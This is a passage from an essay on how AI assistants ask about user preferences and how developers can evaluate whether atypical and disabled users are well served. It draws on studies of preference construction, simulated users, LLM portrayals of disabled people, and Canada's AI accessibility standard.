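The samples total 71 words, which is a burden for someone who already finds answers too long. So the assistant should offer them only at the user's second or third request for something shorter, and let the user choose one by replying with a number. It should write the samples for the user's actual task, so that the chosen one is already the start of the answer.

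### When the choices steer the answer

If people form preferences while answering, the choices on offer can influence what they come to want. Slovic describes an experiment about two road-safety programmes, in which 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, an assistant might get one answer by asking a user to choose between two samples and another by offering a slider that sets the length.

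Slovic quotes a description of people who design such surveys as working "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences when they explain treatments, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patients. An assistant that writes the samples has much the same influence on a user's preferences, and much the same responsibility.

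An open option, such as "something else, or a mixture", is the obvious safeguard. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* (2009) reports that people were most confident in their decisions when they could both use suggested critiques and make their own. However, Zheng and colleagues' experiment showed that confidence doesn't guarantee a good fit.

People may also ignore the option to reply in their own words at first. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of an AI that helped people find new content, all 12 participants clicked on suggested options in the first round instead of typing. Four of them wanted to type freely in later rounds, once they had a direction. An assistant should therefore keep inviting free replies after the first choice.

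The assistant can also present samples in ways that put less pressure on the user. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished draft, which is a reason to keep samples short and rough. Numbering the samples is safer than labeling them "simple" or "recommended", because some people will avoid a sample labeled "simple" and others will defer to one labeled "recommended". The assistant should also vary the order of the samples.

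Preferences for Global Access' *Requirements for First Discovery* (2015) warns that a relative or professional who helps with the tool may enter wrong information because of mistaken assumptions about the user. It calls for a final check of all the settings. An AI assistant should do this check with the person who will read its answers, even if a daughter or support worker typed the request.

The best protection is probably to let people revise their choice after using what they chose. Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people repeated their decisions and saw the results, though inconsistency was also penalized heavily in those markets. In Kim and colleagues' study, only four of the 75 conversations contained a real change of mind, but people spent an average of about 15 minutes on the task. That is too short to find out whether a format is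 still comfortable after a week.

An assistant should therefore save the choice as provisional and in enough detail to be useful later. For the person who picked sample 3, it should save "chose one step at a time for router instructions" rather than "prefers brief answers", which would be wrong. The next time they set up a device, the assistant can give the first step with a button for the full list, and stop splitting the instructions up if they press the button every time.

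## How can we tell whether atypical users are served?

An assistant can ask good questions, offer drafts and save what it learns, and still fail some of its users. Developers who look only at average satisfaction may never notice. Suppose 98% of users rate an assistant 9 out of 10, while the other 2% can't use its answers and rate it 1. The mean is

$$0.98 \times 9 + 0.02 \times 1 = 8.84,$$

which would please most developers. Three possible changes affect this mean and two other measures as follows:

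| | Mean of all users | Mean of the 2% | Share of users below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.84 | 1 | 2% |
| Slightly nicer answers raise the 98% to 9.2 | 9.04 | 1 | 2% |
| Half of the 2% get answers they rate 9 | 8.92 | 5 | 1% |
| Half of the 2% give up and leave | 8.92 | 1 | 1% |

The change that does nothing for the 2% raises the overall mean the most, more than a complete fix for them, which would raise it only to 9.00. The mean also rises by the same amount whether half of the badly served users get help or leave. The share of users below a usable threshold is also the same in both cases. The mean score among the 2% does differ, but a 5 could mean that they all find the assistant mediocre or that half of them still can't use it. Developers should therefore keep track of people who stop using the assistant, and ask some of them why.

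Developers can test an assistant against specific needs, without depending on who answers a survey. For example, a test user could ask for keyboard commands, and the developer could check whether any step in the answer requires a mouse. Some tests can use real assistive software. *ScreenAudit* (2025) describes a system that operates phone apps through a screen reader and has a language model look for errors. Developers could check an assistant's tables in the same way. However, these tests cover only the needs that somebody has thought of.

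### People who are rare in every group

The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends reporting accuracy for the worst-served subgroup alongside the average. This would reveal the problem if the 2% all belonged to a group that the developers measured. But if the developers test 50 blind users, and 49 rate the assistant 9 while one rates it 1, the subgroup's mean is again 8.84. An average for wheelchair users could likewise hide the woman who pushes her chair backwards.

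Some people are rare because of a combination of attributes. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), which gives guidance on people who differ from an AI system's training data, points out that knowing about people with each attribute isn't enough to know about people with both. A voice assistant with captions might pass its tests with blind users, who listen, and with deaf users, who read the screen, but a deafblind person who reads braille might be unable to hear the assistant or read the captions.

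If each of two attributes occurs independently in 2% of people, only 0.04% have both. Developers would need a random sample of 75,000 people to expect 30 with both attributes, and 20 attributes make 190 such pairs. At some point, reading the worst conversations individually is more useful than dividing users into smaller groups. One blind user's complaint can show that a set of instructions can't be followed without a mouse, however few people share the problem.

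### What to record when an assistant asks

An evaluation of elicitation should follow each need from the first question to the final answer. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two assistants, and 20 of them have a need that the default doesn't meet. The figures are invented:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs found | 16 | 12 |
| Needs missed | 4 | 8 |
| Needs found and then met | 8 | 11 |
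| False assumptions about what users need | 60 | 5 |
| Questions per user | 3 | 1 |
| Time most users spend replying | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time a switch user spends replying | 4.5 minutes | 10 seconds |

B is more useful than A because it acts on nearly everything it learns, but a test that only compared an assistant's notes with users' real needs would favour A. Averages can also hide how much effort some users make. If one user in 50 types with a switch, the average time spent answering A's questions is still only about 20 seconds.

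To count the needs an assistant misses, researchers have to know participants' needs in advance. They could ask participants about these privately, then have them use the assistant for an ordinary task. For each missed need, the researchers should record whether the assistant never asked, the participant chose not to say, or the assistant misunderstood the reply. Developers should change the assistant's questions if it never asked about a need, and have it confirm its understanding if it misunderstood a reply.

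Researchers should also ask participants whether the answer met their need, because automatic scores can be misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight. An automatic check compares the final state of a database with the expected one. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. But users also make mistakes. For example, some participants accepted a smart lock that would arrive too late. Researchers should therefore also compare the answer with the needs people stated beforehand.

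### Simulated users are too easy to help

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so most experiments on clarifying questions have a language model play the user. Some evidence suggests this can work. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with 107 people who had 909 conversations about maths or writing documents. Simulators were more realistic when they had a profile of the person's knowledge and writing style. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that the simulators' rankings of assistants correlated strongly with people's rankings, but only on these two narrow tasks.

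Zhou and colleagues found larger problems when they had 31 simulators do the same 165 tasks as people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details at once and complained less than people did. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and telling one model how real customers behave lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

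This is a serious problem for tests of elicitation, because the assistant has nothing to ask a user who volunteers everything. The simulated users in PrefDisco had the opposite fault and volunteered nothing. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real messages with a model's versions of them, and the largest difference was also in how the writers paced information.

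Simulators can also represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench. They chose tasks on which an agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. The agent succeeded about as often with Americans who spoke Standard American English (50.6%), but less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) and less often still with those aged 55 or over (33.4%), though that last group had only 22 people. A developer who relied on the simulator would have missed this gap.

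Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators make hard tasks look too hard, but this could be partly due to chance. They measured difficulty with only five runs per task, and a task that failed all five times through bad luck would probably go better next time with any user. This kind of chance can't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

### Simulated disabled people

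None of these experiments compared simulated disabled users with real ones, but other studies have examined how models portray disabled people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 groups. They compared the models' answers with group members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations, collected from 3,200 participants in total.

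On questions about life with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members, so the models would be especially poor substitutes for people who differ from the rest of their group.

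Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models write social media posts as if they were disabled people and compared them with 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users. An automatic measure of sentiment rated more than 96% of each model's posts positive and 53% of the real posts negative. The real posts may overstate how unhappy disabled people are, because one of the six forums was about depression and people often post when something is wrong. But GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression on another automatic measure, even when the model was imitating a depressed person. A simulated user this cheerful might not complain about an answer that a real person couldn't use.

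These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the tuning that gives assistants their defaults may be one cause of the problem. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that on half of the survey questions tested, models took the same side whatever demographic profile they had. It suggests that training on human feedback makes models less able to simulate people with less widely accepted views. If so, a simulator may be least realistic for the users whom an assistant's defaults suit worst.

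Developers can't easily filter out the stereotypes either. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a stereotype detector to a system that imitates people with Down syndrome. The detector scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but the researchers had created most of the examples by having GPT-4 expand a set of 30 sentences. Ten caregivers and professionals gave their opinions of the system, but no one with Down syndrome did.

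Simulated users also leave out the physical effort of using an assistant. A model can write "I use a screen reader", but it doesn't have to listen to a long answer, find its place again or type a reply with one switch, so researchers can't learn from it how tiring a question is.

Simulations are still useful for finding obvious failures. If an assistant recommends a route with steps to a simulated user who asked for a step-free one, developers can tell something is wrong without human participants. A successful simulation is much weaker evidence that the assistant serves real users. Simulations can also help designers examine their own assumptions. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool that lets designers edit assumptions about a neurodivergent user and see how they affect a fixed task, without treating the result as a neurodivergent person's testimony.

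Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare assistants on a broad set of tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the ranking holds. When the evaluation concerns atypical users, those people should include some who have the needs being studied.

### Canada's standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) turns some of these ideas into requirements. It defines "statistical discrimination" as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are far from the average in the data. According to the definition, proportional representation can't fix this, as Treviranus also argues.

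The requirements would affect an assistant in several ways:

| Requirement | Possible result for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Report performance separately for disabled people | Scores for them appear beside the average |
| Base risk assessments on more than the majority's risks and benefits | A rare but unusable answer counts as a serious failure |
| Pay disabled people or their organisations to test a system before use | Testers find problems that simulated users miss |
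| Keep a public registry of harms and barriers | One person's complaint goes on record |
| Stop using a system that no longer meets accessibility criteria | The organisation withdraws an update that breaks screen-reader use |

The registry could be the most useful of these for people who are rare in every group, since nobody has to find 30 similar users before reporting a problem. The standard also covers small harms that build up over time, and organisations can't delay protection against serious or irreversible harm just because they can't measure the risk precisely.

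The standard is voluntary, though a law or regulation could make it mandatory. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it, but can recommend its standards, which are meant for federally regulated entities such as banks and airlines, to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act. The law firm Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless points out that the standard's obligations for organisations that develop, buy, use or oversee AI are broad and specific.

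The standard's definition of AI includes systems that create content, so it covers general-purpose assistants. But according to its introduction, this edition addresses "automated decision tools that preceded large language models", and many of its protections concern decisions about people. For example, disabled people must be able to choose an equivalent alternative to an AI-assisted decision, which would help someone applying for a loan more than someone asking an assistant to plan a walk.

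The accessibility requirements apply more directly. A bank that followed them would have to make its assistant's output meet an existing technical standard, which should prevent uncoded tables. No clause specifies when an assistant should ask a question, but the definition of equity includes the words "the individual is engaged to determine the needs", which is a fair description of elicitation.

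### The Trust Meter

The Trust Meter is a guidance document meant to help organisations follow the Canadian standard. Treviranus and two other members of the standard's committee also worked on it. The document is not binding and doesn't prescribe particular techniques. It covers systems that classify people for decisions and systems that inform or advise a person who will make a decision, so it can apply to an assistant.

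For systems with a single task, such as screening job applicants, OCAD University recommends checking how similar each new case is to the training examples. If a case is very different, the system should pass it to a human reviewer or handle it in some other special way.

One common measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*. Suppose a system uses an applicant's age and years of work. If *x* and *y* are the applicant's distances from the average on each, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

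$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If age and years of work have a correlation of 0.9, an applicant who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5 from the average applicant. An applicant of the same age who is 1.5 standard deviations below average in years of work, perhaps because of a long illness, has a distance of about 6.7. With normally distributed data, 99% of people would be within about 3, so the system should flag the second applicant, even though neither their age nor their years of work would be unusual alone.

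This method can't help the screen-reader user who asks an assistant to compare phone plans, because nothing in the request is unusual. For general-purpose systems, OCAD University instead recommends guardrails. These inspect requests and answers, and can warn the user or send the request elsewhere. The university also suggests having the model ask clarifying questions, but doesn't explain how to choose them.

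It also suggests that organisations secretly give human reviewers artificial cases with known answers, to check that the reviewers are still paying attention. Developers could easily adapt this by occasionally sending an assistant requests from test users with known needs, especially after an update.

### Cost, small samples and privacy

Testing with disabled people costs money, and developers would have to repeat some tests whenever they changed the model. Reusable automatic tests would limit the cost, as would the approach Zhou and colleagues recommend. If an assistant has 100 million users, a failure that affects only 0.1% of them leaves 100,000 people without answers they can use. A small organisation that buys an assistant has a stronger case for sharing the cost with others, perhaps through a common set of tests.

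Samples of disabled people are often small. The studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) include ones with six, 15 and 22 disabled participants, and several that report no participants. But a small sample is enough to reveal a common failure. If an assistant fails half of the people with some need, a test with five of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure. Ruling out a less common failure takes more people. If 30 participants have no problems, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

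Privacy is harder to protect. In Verfassungsblog, Duell-Piening warns that a few linked facts about someone, such as their migration background, sexual orientation and disability, may be enough to identify them. She also objects to making people disclose irrelevant information to use a service.

Most of the tests described here need only volunteers, so developers don't have to collect a diagnosis from every user. Researchers can also record needs instead of diagnoses. This reduces the privacy risk, but someone with a very rare combination of needs might still be recognisable. Accessibility Standards Canada acknowledges that disability data is "highly unique", yet it requires organisations to make re-identification impossible, which may not be achievable for the people who differ most from everyone else. A public registry could protect them better by describing the barrier instead of the person,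 for example "the instructions for changing a password required a mouse".
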